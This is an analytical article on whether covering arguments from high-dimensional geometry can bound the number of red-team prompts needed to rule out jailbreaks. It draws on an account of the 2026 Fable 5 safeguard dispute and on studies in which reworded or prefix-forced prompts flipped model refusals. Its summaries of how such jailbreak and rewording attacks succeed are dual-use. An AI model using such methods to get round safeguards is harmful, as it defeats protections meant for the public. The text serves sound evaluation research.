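# Can Covering Arguments Bound the Number of Red-Team Prompts Needed to Rule Out Jailbreaks?

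## Jailbreaks, red-team tests and what it means to rule something out

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to other text, called the *prompt*. The model processes a prompt as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, and a rare one may take several. Because a capable model can help with harmful work, developers add *safeguards*. Some safeguards train the model to refuse certain requests, and others are separate programs that monitor the conversation and cut it off. A *jailbreak* is a prompt, or a way of writing prompts, that makes a model produce output its safeguards should have blocked.

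Developers and governments use *red teams*, people or programs that attack a model, to find jailbreaks before anyone else does. When a red team finds a jailbreak, the developer has something to repair. If it finds none, the model may be sound, or it may have *residual jailbreaks*, which are undetected jailbreaks that remain after testing. According to the covering argument, which comes from high-dimensional geometry, ruling out residual jailbreaks would take more tests than anyone could feasibly run, even if every test found nothing.

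### What a red-team test measures

A *narrow* jailbreak gets one behaviour out of the model and little else, while a *universal* jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks a whole class of harmful outputs. Universal jailbreaks worry developers more because an attacker who has one does not need to find a new technique for each task.

A person or program, called the *judge*, must also decide whether each output counts as a jailbreak, which can take a lot of work. In *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), attack programs made hundreds of thousands of attempts on 7,826 harmful requests, and a panel of three judge models then re-examined every apparent success and decided by majority vote. Jailbreak claims made by people need checking too. Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek in June 2026 that a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Anthropic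 reviewed the examples and concluded that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources.

With a judge, testers can compute an *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer. The rate rises with more attempts, so ASR@N means the rate after N attempts at each request. If an attack gets harmful answers to 10 of 200 requests on the first try and to 30 of the 200 within ten tries, its ASR is 5% and its ASR@10 is 15%.

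Such a rate depends on the requests, the attack and the judge as much as on the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report it published with Fable 5, gives several figures for that model. An outside partner got no harmful answers to single requests about cyberattacks, with or without 30 publicly known jailbreaks. An automated red-teaming agent, which could talk to the model for up to 400 turns and rewind whenever it hit a block, completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks. The same agent completed 73% on Claude Opus 4.7 and 57% on Opus 4.8, two older models. When Fable 5 received harmful requests across 16 policy areas and seven languages, with no jailbreak technique or system prompt, about 3% of its answers facilitated the harm. These figures don't contradict each other because they come from different tests.

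### The Fable 5 episode

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 went to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners who do defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5's safeguards were therefore very important. A probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations, and passes anything suspicious to a *classifier*, a separate model that helps decide whether to block the conversation. If it is blocked, Opus 4.8 answers instead on most interfaces.

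Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* reports that red teams attacked these safeguards for thousands of hours in total before launch, and that no tester found a universal jailbreak. The System Card gives the breakdown. A public bounty, run with the security company Gray Swan, drew about 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours of effort and produced two jailbreaks, each of which worked on only one task. Participants attacked Opus 4.8 behind similar safeguards, and they could not automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block. A smaller private contest on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded.

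Specialists got further. Red-teamers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, took a few hours to develop a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. In about two more days they extended it to some multi-step work, though they could not reliably get the model to complete a long task from start to finish, and they were still testing when it was released. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, found a strategy that got Opus 4.8, behind Fable's safeguards, to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. Adapting the strategy to the launch version took five days. Pre-launch testing therefore found jailbreaks but no universal one, and how strongly this suggests that none exists depends on how the testers searched.

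Two days after the release, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised a concern with senior officials. Amazon researchers had used a series of prompts to get information about cyberattacks that the model should have withheld (Nolan, 2026, *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model*). On the evening of 12 June, the government imposed export controls that barred every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

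What Amazon found remains in dispute. Anthropic says the technique led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. It also says that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and saw a copy of the findings, also described the prompts as support for defensive work. But The Atlantic's *The White House Is Ratcheting Up Its War Against Anthropic* (2026) quotes a White House spokesperson calling the jailbreak "very serious". The administration made little of its evidence public, so outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's and Moussouris's descriptions.

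The government's case does not depend entirely on how serious that one finding was. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had identified a jailbreak, that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. According to Nolan's summary, other officials told Politico that the controls were a last resort after hours of asking. The government could reasonably argue that if the capability the safeguards restrict is as unusual as Anthropic maintains, a bypass matters even when the first people to use it obtain nothing special, because the next people might. Amodei replied that the bypass was narrow. Anthropic added that recalling models over narrow potential jailbreaks would, as a general standard, stop nearly all new releases in the industry.

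Sacks described a request to repair one flaw. WIRED reported a much larger demand, that the guardrails be impossible to circumvent.

Anthropic first trained a new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks that technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. By 27 June some agencies had judged Fable 5 safe to return, but the Pentagon and the National Security Agency had yet to agree, according to Axios' *Scoop: Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) quotes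 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who described two weeks of work to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests.

When Anthropic announced the model's return, it repeated that it is "probably impossible" to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks, and that it expected people to find more of them in Fable 5. The government thus let the model back on the market while its developer was predicting further bypasses. The two weeks of testing had not established that the guardrails were impossible to circumvent.

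### Three claims

When someone announces that testing has ruled out jailbreaks, the announcement can mean any of the following.

- Claim A: no jailbreak exists.
- Claim B: the chance that a prompt drawn from a named distribution is a jailbreak is below some number p.
- Claim C: no attacker with a given budget will find a jailbreak.

Claim A covers every prompt the model can accept, including those nobody will ever type, so one counterexample refutes it. Language models usually pick tokens with some randomness, so a prompt can fail nine times and work on the tenth. A strict version of claim A therefore has to cover every answer the model might give to every prompt. The demand reported by WIRED would require this claim. Restricting it to universal jailbreaks makes it weaker, but it still covers every prompt, and testers' failure to find a universal jailbreak doesn't establish that none exists.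 Anthropic made this distinction on 12 June, when it said that someone would likely find one eventually.

Claim B needs a value for p and a *test distribution*, the probability distribution from which the test prompts come. Announcements often leave these out. The 99% figure for the new classifier is roughly a claim of this type. It puts the failure rate below 1% for attempts that use Amazon's technique, but the announcement does not describe how Anthropic varied those attempts, and the figure does not cover other techniques. Even a small p can allow many jailbreaks. Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people. If they sent 100 million prompts a day, and claim B held for their prompts with p at one in a million, there could still be close to a hundred jailbreaks a day.

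Claim C is about search, and it means little until someone specifies the attacker's budget, which may count hours, money, queries to the model, skill or kinds of access. The System Card comes fairly close to doing so. Anthropic did not expect its classifiers to be perfectly robust, but did expect them to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. Whether the UK institute's results fit that expectation depends on the attackers' goal. The safeguards failed within hours if the goal was an answer to a single question, but held throughout the reported testing if the goal was reliable completion of long tasks. A usable version of claim C therefore has to specify the attacker's goal as well as the budget.

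Claim A implies claims B and C, but neither of them implies A, because jailbreaks can exist and still be rare or hard to find. Claim B gives only weak support to claim C, because an attacker does not draw prompts at random from a test distribution. An attacker who sees which attempts nearly worked will write more like them.

All three claims depend on the judge's definition of a jailbreak, and the Fable 5 dispute was partly about that definition. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, a zone it calls the *safety margin*. A prompt that gets past only this margin still produces output that the safeguards should have blocked, so it is a jailbreak by the usual definition. Anthropic classifies such jailbreaks as minor, and it put every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June in that class.

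After the model's return, Anthropic published a draft severity scale, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). A finding's level depends on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack and how easily an attacker can obtain it. A finding that takes an attacker no further than existing tools is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores. In one of the worked examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw, in December 2021, when by assumption no other tool could, and the finding ranks as severe. The same finding today would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw. So if a tester counts only findings above CJS-0, claim A could go from false to true without any change to the model.

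Anthropic used more careful wording later, in the system card for the successor model, Fable 5.1, where it wrote that it had not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. This statement covers only the top band of the scale and reports the outcome of a search.

### The covering argument

The geometric argument represents every possible prompt as a point in a high-dimensional space and assumes that a test that finds no jailbreak is evidence only about prompts within some small distance of the one tested. To rule out jailbreaks, the neighbourhoods of the tested prompts must together *cover* the space. The number of neighbourhoods needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so any set of tests that a red team could actually run leaves almost the whole space unexamined.

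If this argument works, it counts against establishing claim A by testing. It does not directly affect claim B, because a bound on probability can hold even if large regions are unexamined, as long as prompts from the named distribution rarely fall in them. It does not settle claim C either, since a gap in the cover helps an attacker only if it contains a jailbreak that the attacker can reach within the budget.

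Even against claim A, the secure part of the argument is that the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, which is a standard result in geometry. The rest depends on assumptions about language models. Prompts are sequences of separate tokens, so someone has to choose how to measure the distance between them. The size of the neighbourhood covered by one clean test depends on the model, and changing a single word might be enough to leave it. The number of dimensions that matter may also be far smaller than the number of coordinates used to represent a prompt, in which case far fewer tests would be needed.

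## How many points cover a high-dimensional space

The sound part of the covering argument is the count of points. For a distance ε, a *cover* is a set of points such that every point of the space lies within ε of at least one of them. The *covering number*, N(ε), is the size of the smallest cover. Here each point is a test, and ε is the distance within which a clean test rules out jailbreaks.

A grid is the easiest cover to build. On a line of length 1, ten points at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95 are enough to put every position on the line within 0.05 of one of them. With ten points per axis, a square takes 100 points, a cube takes 1,000, and a cube in d dimensions takes 10^d. The mathematician Richard Bellman encountered this growth in the 1950s, when he considered optimising a function by trying every point of a grid, and he named it the *curse of dimensionality*. With ten points per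 axis in 20 dimensions, a computer would have to evaluate the function 10^20 times.

If distance means straight-line distance, a grid does even worse than this count suggests. Each grid point is the center of a small cell whose corners are 0.05 × √d away. That distance is 0.05 on a line, but in 100 dimensions it is 0.5, half the side of the whole cube. So 10^100 tests on a grid would still leave some points half a side away from the nearest test. A better arrangement might need far fewer points than a grid. To rule that out, we need a bound that holds for every arrangement.

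### Comparing volumes

The standard bound comes from comparing volumes. The version here follows the graduate textbook *High-Dimensional Probability* (Vershynin, 2025) and concerns the unit ball, the set of all points within distance 1 of a centre. The unit ball is a disc in two dimensions and an ordinary solid ball in three.

A ball of radius ε in d dimensions has ε^d times the volume of the unit ball. If N of these small balls cover the unit ball, their volumes must add up to at least its volume, so N × ε^d ≥ 1 and N ≥ (1/ε)^d. This lower bound holds for any arrangement of the small balls, because the calculation doesn't depend on their positions.

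For the upper bound, we build a cover one point at a time. We start with any point of the unit ball and keep adding points that are more than ε from all the earlier ones. When no such point remains, everything in the ball lies within ε of a chosen point, so the N chosen points form a cover. To bound N, we draw a ball of radius ε/2 around each chosen point. These balls do not overlap, because their centres are more than ε apart, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + ε/2. Comparing volumes again gives N × (ε/2)^d ≤ (1 + ε/2)^d, or N ≤ (1 + 2/ε)^d. This bound holds at every step, so the process must stop.

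Together, the two halves give

(1/ε)^d ≤ N(ε) ≤ (1 + 2/ε)^d.

At ε = 1/2 the lower bound is 2^d and the upper bound is 5^d.

| Dimensions | No cover has fewer points than | Some cover has at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | about 9.8 million |
| 100 | about 10^30 | about 10^70 |
| 1,000 | about 10^301 | about 10^699 |

Even the smaller figure is out of reach in 100 dimensions, so the large gap between the columns hardly matters for red-teaming. A computer that had run a billion tests a second since the Big Bang would have finished about 4 × 10^26, a few thousand times too few. Real test sets are too small even in far fewer dimensions. The public bounty before Fable 5's release drew about 100,000 attempts, and covering the unit ball at ε = 1/2 takes at least 131,072 points in only 17 dimensions. In 100 dimensions, 100,000 balls of radius 1/2 would fill less than one part in 10^25 of the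 unit ball, even if none overlapped.

Even with a large ε, covering a high-dimensional ball can take a huge number of smaller balls. In 1,000 dimensions, covering the unit ball with balls of radius 0.9 takes more than 10^45 of them. At ε = 1, a single ball at the centre covers everything. The number falls so sharply because almost all of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies close to its surface. One of Vershynin's exercises is to prove that more than 99% of the volume lies within 5/d of the surface. In 1,000 dimensions, that is a shell 0.005 thick, and a ball of radius 0.9 around the centre does not reach it. Testers who were slightly wrong about how far from a tested prompt a clean result holds could therefore be wrong about the number of tests needed by dozens of orders of magnitude.

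### The extra cost of random points

The lower bound holds even if testers place every point optimally. Red teams usually can't do that, and a program that generates test prompts is closer to drawing points at random. Many random draws are wasted because they land in regions that earlier draws already covered.

We can measure how much random draws waste by dividing the space into M cells, each equally likely to receive a draw, and counting the draws until every cell contains a point. When k cells are still empty, a draw lands in one of them with probability k/M, so the average wait for the next new cell is M/k draws. These waits add up to M × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M), which for large M is about M ln M + 0.58M. This is the *coupon collector's problem*, in which a shopper buys boxes of cereal until they own one of every coupon. For 1,024 cells, the average is about 7,700 draws. The last empty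 cell alone takes an average of 1,024 draws, as many as a tester who could choose the cells would need to cover all of them.

The same logarithm appears for actual covers. The *covering radius* of a set of points is the largest distance from any location in the space to the nearest point in the set. With n well-placed points in d dimensions, it shrinks like n^(-1/d). Reznikov and Saff (2015), in *The covering radius of randomly distributed points on a manifold*, proved that for random points on spheres, cubes and smooth surfaces it is larger by a factor of about (log n)^(1/d). Equivalently, a random sample of the order of ε^(-d) × log(1/ε) points is very likely to be a cover. *Points on manifolds with asymptotically optimal covering radius* (2016) treats the logarithm as a failure to be optimal, while Reznikov and Saff describe random points as covering relatively well. Their description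 seems right in high dimensions, where the factor is small. For 10^30 points in 100 dimensions, it is about 1.04, ignoring constants. Random testing needs more points than ideal testing, but the number is large almost entirely because of the dimension.

That holds only if random draws can land everywhere. In an example from Reznikov and Saff, the space is the line from 0 to 1 plus an isolated point at 2, and the sampling procedure picks uniformly from the line. However many points it picks, the isolated point stays at least 1 away from all of them. If that point had any positive probability, the sample would eventually include it, though at a probability of one in a billion this would take a billion draws on average. Likewise, if a red team generates its prompts from templates, running the generator for longer won't reach any kind of prompt that the templates never produce.

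### From a cover to a guarantee

A cover puts a test near every point, but testers learn nothing about untested points unless the model behaves similarly at nearby points. They therefore need a limit on how quickly its behaviour can change with distance.

Suppose the judge gives every point x a *harm score* f(x), and an output counts as a jailbreak when its score exceeds a threshold τ. Suppose also that the score has *Lipschitz constant* L, meaning that it never changes by more than L per unit of distance. In symbols, |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × (distance from x to y) for every pair of points. Then testers can obtain a guarantee:

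If every point in the space is within distance ε of a tested point, and every tested point scores at most τ − Lε, then no point in the space scores above τ.

This holds because every point x lies within ε of some tested point t, so f(x) is at most f(t) + Lε, which is at most (τ − Lε) + Lε = τ.

The guarantee requires every test to score at least Lε below the jailbreak threshold τ, because the score can rise by that much within a distance ε of the test. A test that scores s therefore rules out jailbreaks within a distance of (τ − s)/L. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, with τ = 0.5 and L = 1. A test that scores 0 covers everything within 0.5, one that scores 0.4 covers everything within 0.1, and one that scores exactly 0.5 is not a jailbreak but covers only itself. The effect of these smaller distances on the number of tests grows with dimension. In 10 dimensions, tests that all score 0 could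 in principle cover the unit ball with as few as 1,024 points. If they all score 0.25, each covers half the distance, and the minimum rises to 4^10, a little over a million.

Engineers use such certificates outside language models. *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates* (Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz, 2021) mentions a function in nuclear engineering whose output is a multiplication factor, where a higher factor means a higher nuclear hazard. Safety authorities may want proof of how high the factor can go, and an engineer who can only evaluate the function at chosen points has to prove it with a finite number of evaluations. A red team that can send prompts but can't see inside the model is in much the same position. Its task is harder in one way, because Bachoc and colleagues assume that each evaluation returns the exact value, whereas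 a language model picks its tokens with some randomness, so a single answer gives only a rough estimate of a prompt's harm score.

### A bump between the tests

A cover is enough for the guarantee. It is also necessary, if all the testers know about the score is its Lipschitz constant.

To prove this, suppose that some point z is farther than h/L from every test. Define a bump around z by

g(x) = max(0, h − L × (distance from x to z)).

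The bump g is a cone of height h with its peak at z. It falls at slope L and reaches zero at distance h/L from z, and every test is farther away than that. By the triangle inequality, the distance to z cannot change by more than the distance moved, so g has Lipschitz constant at most L and is one of the functions the testers are considering. If every test scored 0, the results fit g as well as they fit a score that is 0 everywhere. If h is also greater than τ, the peak of g is a jailbreak, and no analysis of the test results could have excluded it.

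When every test scores 0, covering the space at distance τ/L guarantees that nothing scores above τ. If the tests don't cover the space at that distance, some point lies farther than τ/L from all of them, and its score could exceed τ. The smallest number of clean tests that can rule out a jailbreak is therefore exactly N(τ/L), which for the unit ball is at least (L/τ)^d. Scores of 0 are the best case, because any higher score shrinks the distance that a test covers.

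Choosing each test in light of earlier results doesn't save any tests in the worst case. Nesterov (2012) proves this in a set of lecture slides, *Intrinsic complexity of Black-Box Optimization*. He divides a cube into p^d equal cells and imagines an opponent who answers 0 to every query. If the tester stops after fewer than p^d queries, at least one cell contains no queried point. The opponent then chooses a function that is 0 at every queried point and has a dip in the untouched cell. (Nesterov is looking for a minimum. For a maximum, the dip would be a bump.) Since every answer is the same, the tester has nothing to adapt to and could have written out the whole list of queries beforehand.

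Nesterov's bound for finding the minimum to within ε is (L/2ε)^d queries, with distance measured as the largest difference in any one coordinate. For L = 2 and ε = 0.1, this is 10^d, the same as a grid with ten points per axis. Under that distance, a plain grid is the best possible method in the worst case.

These proofs show what testers can conclude from clean results and a value of L. They don't show that a bump exists, or even that one is likely. In a real model, no opponent places the jailbreak wherever nobody tested, and someone who knows more about the model may have good reason to dismiss most of the bumps consistent with those results and that L.

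Not every function is as hard as the worst case, and Bachoc and colleagues worked out how the cost varies. They separate finding a function's highest point from certifying that it is the highest. For a constant function, the first query already finds a maximum, since every point is one. Certifying to within ε that nothing is higher still takes about (L/ε)^d queries, "so as to be sure there is no hidden bump" of greater height. For other functions, they proved that the number of queries is nearly proportional to the integral over the space of

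1 / (max f − f(x) + ε)^d.

Regions where the function is close to its maximum contribute the most to the integral. In 10 dimensions with ε = 0.1, a region where the function equals its maximum contributes 10^10 per unit of volume, while a region 0.4 below it contributes 2^10, or about a thousand. A function with one high peak over a low plain therefore needs far fewer queries to certify than a plateau, because testers can space their queries widely on the plain.

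A red team that has found no jailbreaks can't get the full benefit of this reduction. Finding a peak well above τ would let it certify with fewer prompts that no other score was much higher, but that peak would itself be a jailbreak. Without one, the testers have to measure how far each region falls below the threshold, and if scores start at 0, that gap can't exceed τ. This brings the number of prompts needed back to about (L/τ)^d at best.

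All of this assumes that L is known, but testers can't determine it from the tests. The slope between two tested points gives only a lower bound on L, because the score could spike between them without changing at either point. Bachoc and colleagues note that the exact constant is rarely known in practice. They assume that the user can supply a valid upper bound, and their results suggest that no certifying method can work without one. If the value supplied is too low, the certificate guarantees nothing. Choosing a high value to be safe greatly increases the testing required, since doubling L multiplies the lower bound on the number of tests by 2^d.

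### The premises

The covering-number argument that testing would take an impossible number of prompts depends on a distance between prompts, a limit on how fast the harm score changes with that distance, a value for the number of dimensions, and the assumption that every region of the space matters equally.

The distance has to be chosen first because the other quantities depend on it. In 100 dimensions, the grid with ten points per axis covers the space at radius 0.05 if distance means the largest difference in any coordinate, but only at radius 0.5 if it means straight-line distance. Changing the units makes no difference, since L changes to compensate. A distance that places harmful prompts close together and far from harmless ones might make a large difference, but geometry doesn't help us choose one for text.

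The smoothness limit, L, lets a test rule out jailbreaks near the point tested as well as at it. Without this limit, a bump in a continuous space can be arbitrarily narrow, and no finite number of tests can exclude it. Even a covering argument that concludes testing is hopeless needs a specific L, because the number of tests required depends on it. If L were so small that the score could not rise from 0 to τ within the unit ball's radius, one clean test at the centre would be enough in any number of dimensions.

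The exponential bounds above are for a ball, and other shapes with the same number of coordinates can have far smaller covers. Vershynin proves that a solid with flat faces and V corners, if it fits inside the unit ball, has a cover at distance 1/√k with at most V^k points, whatever the dimension. For example, the points in 1,000 dimensions whose coordinates have absolute values summing to at most 1 form a solid with 2,000 corners. Taking k = 4 gives a cover at ε = 1/2 with at most 2,000^4 points, or 1.6 × 10^13. That is a lot of tests, but the unit ball needs more than 10^301 points at the same distance. So the number of coordinates alone does not establish that testing is hopeless, even if prompts vary in as many directions as they have coordinates.

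A cover fails if it misses even one tiny neighbourhood, however unlikely anyone is to go there. A weaker requirement is to have a point in every ball that holds at least a fraction ε of a sphere's total area. Reznikov and Saff compare the two. A cover at distance ε takes a number of points proportional to ε^(-d), while the weaker requirement takes a number proportional to 1/ε, so the exponent no longer depends on the dimension. Random points also meet the weaker requirement, but their number must grow by another logarithmic factor. The weaker requirement helps with claim B, which is about probability, but not with claim A, since a jailbreak may sit in a region whose share of the area is smaller than ε.

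## Prompts as token sequences: how many there are and how far one test speaks for its neighbours

Unlike the points of a ball, prompts up to any given length are finite in number. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^L prompts of length L, because each position can hold any token. At 20 tokens, roughly the length of an ordinary sentence, there are 10^100 possible prompts.

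Because the set is finite, testers could in principle rule out jailbreaks by trying every prompt, without assuming anything about smoothness. There are 10^10 prompts of two tokens, and a red team running 1,000 a second would finish in about 116 days. Three tokens give 10^15 prompts, which would take the same team almost 32,000 years. So if users can type whatever they like, exhaustive testing becomes impractical at three tokens.

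Testing every prompt works much better when the developer restricts the input. A form that builds its prompt from ten menus, with four options in each, can produce only 4^10 = 1,048,576 prompts, and the same team would test them all in under 18 minutes. If the model always picks its most likely next token, so that a prompt always gets the same answer, testing each prompt once establishes claim A for that form, as long as the judge makes no mistakes. If the model's answers vary, the testers have to send each prompt many times, and they can still miss an answer that comes up once in a million.

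### Covering prompts by changed tokens

For longer prompts, each clean test has to cover more than the prompt tested, which requires a measure of distance between prompts. The simplest measure for two prompts of equal length is the *Hamming distance*, the number of positions at which their tokens differ. Suppose a clean test of a 20-token prompt ruled out jailbreaks among all 20-token prompts that differ from it in at most five positions.

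There are 15,504 ways to choose five positions out of 20, and 100,000^5 = 10^25 ways to fill them. One test therefore covers at most 15,504 × 10^25 prompts, or about 1.55 × 10^29. (The true figure is slightly lower, because this count includes some prompts more than once.) Dividing the number of prompts by the number that one test covers gives the minimum number of tests:

10^100 / (1.55 × 10^29) ≈ 6 × 10^70.

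This is the earlier volume comparison, but it counts prompts instead of measuring volume. The public bounty's 100,000 attempts would cover less than one part in 10^65 of all possible 20-token prompts.

For a vocabulary of V tokens, prompts of length L and a distance of r changes, the same steps give

V^(L−r) / C(L,r) ≤ N(r) ≤ V^(L−r),

where C(L,r) is the number of ways to choose r positions out of L. The upper bound comes from a simple cover. Fix the last r tokens and run through every combination of the others, and any prompt will then differ from some test only in its last r tokens. In the example, the smallest cover has somewhere between 6 × 10^70 and 10^75 prompts. The exponent is L − r, the number of tokens that have to match. The size of the model's internal vectors doesn't appear anywhere.

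| Changed tokens allowed, out of 20 | Prompts that one test covers, at most | Tests needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10^100 |
| 1 | 2 × 10^6 | 5 × 10^93 |
| 5 | 1.6 × 10^29 | 6 × 10^70 |
| 10 | 1.8 × 10^55 | 5 × 10^44 |
| 15 | 1.6 × 10^79 | 6 × 10^20 |
| 18 | 1.9 × 10^92 | 5 × 10^7 |

Only the last row could be within a red team's reach. In that row, a test that found no jailbreak would have to rule out jailbreaks among all prompts that match it in as few as two token positions. A question about baking bread could easily match a request for a nerve agent in two positions.

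Hamming distance works poorly for text because adding one word at the start of a prompt shifts every later token, so two almost identical prompts can differ in every position. *Edit distance* avoids this by counting insertions, deletions and substitutions. It makes the neighbourhoods larger, but not by enough to help. There are at most about 5 million possible edits to a prompt of this length, so five edits reach fewer than 10^34 prompts, and a cover still needs more than 10^66 tests.

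### Why the embedding space gives the wrong count

A language model converts each token into an *embedding*, a list of numbers, so the bounds for a continuous ball might seem to apply to language models. If each embedding has 4,096 numbers, a 20-token prompt is a point in 81,920 dimensions. If we scale the space so that every prompt lies inside the unit ball, covering the ball at ε = 1/2 takes at least 2^81,920 points, or about 10^24,660.

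But only 10^100 prompts of that length exist. Testing each one once is a perfect cover, so no cover of the prompts needs more than 10^100 tests, whatever the dimension. The larger number comes from also covering regions that contain no text.

Those regions make up nearly all of the space. The model has one embedding for each token in its vocabulary, so each of the 20 positions can hold one of 100,000 vectors, and the vectors in between correspond to no token. Balls of radius 1/2 around all 10^100 prompts would fill less than one part in 10^24,000 of the unit ball. Red teams and users can't send points from these gaps through an ordinary interface. But someone who holds the model's weights can feed it such vectors directly, so the gaps matter for models that anyone can download.

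Designers of defences face the same mismatch. One standard defence for image classifiers adds random noise to every pixel's brightness, and the result is still an image. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, point out that such noise is ill-defined for tokens, since a token plus a little noise is usually not a token. Their defence hides some of the tokens instead.

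### How smooth a language model is

The figure of 6 × 10^70 assumes that a clean test rules out jailbreaks up to five tokens away. With harm scores from 0 to 1 and the threshold at 0.5, as in the earlier example, a test that scores 0 covers a distance of 0.5/L. Covering five tokens therefore requires L to be at most 0.1, which means that changing a single token never moves the harm score by more than 0.1 anywhere in the space of prompts. If a single-token change anywhere takes the score from 0 to 1, L is 1 and the guaranteed distance is half a token, so each test covers only its own prompt and the number of tests returns to 10^100.

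The design of most language models does not by itself guarantee a small L. Most use *self-attention*, which replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of the vectors of all the tokens available to it. The weights depend on how well the vectors match. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that the standard form of this operation has no finite Lipschitz constant if the vectors can be arbitrarily large.

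A toy case shows why. It has three tokens, whose vectors are the single numbers 0, R and −R, and no learned parameters. The first token matches the other two equally well, so its new value is 0. If we move it slightly towards R, it matches R better and −R worse, and its new value changes at a rate of (1 + 2R²)/3 per unit moved. The rate is 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100, and it keeps growing with R, so no single limit works for every R.

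In a real model the embeddings have a maximum size, so the constant is finite. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) bounds the local Lipschitz constant, which applies around a particular input, by C√n, where n is the number of tokens and C depends on the layer's parameters and the maximum size of the vectors. On extracts of real text in BERT and GPT-2, two early language models, the measured constant grew more slowly, roughly as the fourth root of n. On adversarial inputs, built to be as bad as possible for the same networks, it grew as √n. Going from 100 tokens to 10,000 would multiply the constant by about 3 on ordinary text and by 10 on the adversarial inputs. A red team that measured smoothness on ordinary prompts would therefore underestimate L for the prompts it has most reason to worry about.

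These results concern single attention layers, while a harm score depends on the whole model and on the judge. Multiplying the constants of individual layers gives a bound for the whole stack, but the product quickly becomes too large to be useful. Forty layers with a constant of 2 each would give 2^40, or about 10^12, though the true constant could be much smaller. Replacing one token with another is also a jump in the embedding space, and if L times the length of the jump is more than τ, a clean test cannot rule out a jailbreak at even the nearest prompt.

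### Rewordings that flip a refusal

Testers can check the premise more directly by rewording a prompt that the model refused and sending it again. Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, did this with Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They took 97 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a public collection of requests that models should refuse, covering violence, self-harm and discrimination. A program then altered the requests using seven operations:

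- replacing words with near-synonyms
- inserting an adjective or adverb
- deleting one
- changing the first person to the third
- changing the third person to the first
- paraphrasing the whole request
- swapping the social group it mentions for another

The program could apply several operations in a row. It discarded results that were ungrammatical or unnatural. It also discarded results whose meaning had changed too much, unless they were group swaps. At least 40% of the distinct tokens across a reworded prompt and its original had to appear in only one of the two. For a request of ten different words, that means replacing at least three. This left 1,836 reworded prompts from 87 of the 97 requests, and both models received all of them.

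Both models had refused more than 95% of the original requests. In 167 model-request pairs, the model had refused the original and the program had produced at least one rewording. At least one rewording got the model to comply in 11 of these pairs (6.6%). The two models had similar rates, with 6 of 84 pairs for Opus 4.8 and 5 of 83 for GPT-5.5.

Three judge models, voting by majority, flagged 312 flips from refusal to compliance, about 16 times as many as the 19 that human reviewers confirmed. In about half of the flagged cases, the rewording had changed the intent of the request, and in most of the others the model had not really complied.

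The 6.6% probably underestimates how many refusals a rewording can flip. The reviewers checked only cases the judges had flagged, so they could not catch compliance that the judges had mislabelled as refusal. Each pair also received only about 20 rewordings on average, and the program wrote them without using the models' answers. But 3 of the 19 confirmed flips came from swapping one social group for another, which arguably makes a different request. The reviewers' agreement on the flagged cases was also only moderate.

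If a refusal scores 0 and full compliance scores 1, a flip that takes m changed tokens shows that L is at least 1/m. Because L has to hold everywhere, a single flip over three tokens would cut the distance that a clean test can cover from five tokens to one and a half.

Still, flips were rare. In 3,417 trials, models received reworded versions of requests they had refused, and there was about one confirmed flip for every 180 trials. A refusal usually carries over to a rewording that nobody has optimised. That helps with claim B but isn't enough for a cover, which needs the refusal to carry over to every neighbour.

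A test that finds no harmful answer may not even show that the tested prompt is safe. In *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, Zhou and Wang (2026) tested 100 harmful requests on three open-weight models. For each prompt, they forced the model to begin its answer with each of the 100 most likely first tokens in turn, and sampled 100 continuations. For some prompts, the most likely first token never led to a harmful answer in these samples, while another first token led to one at least half the time.

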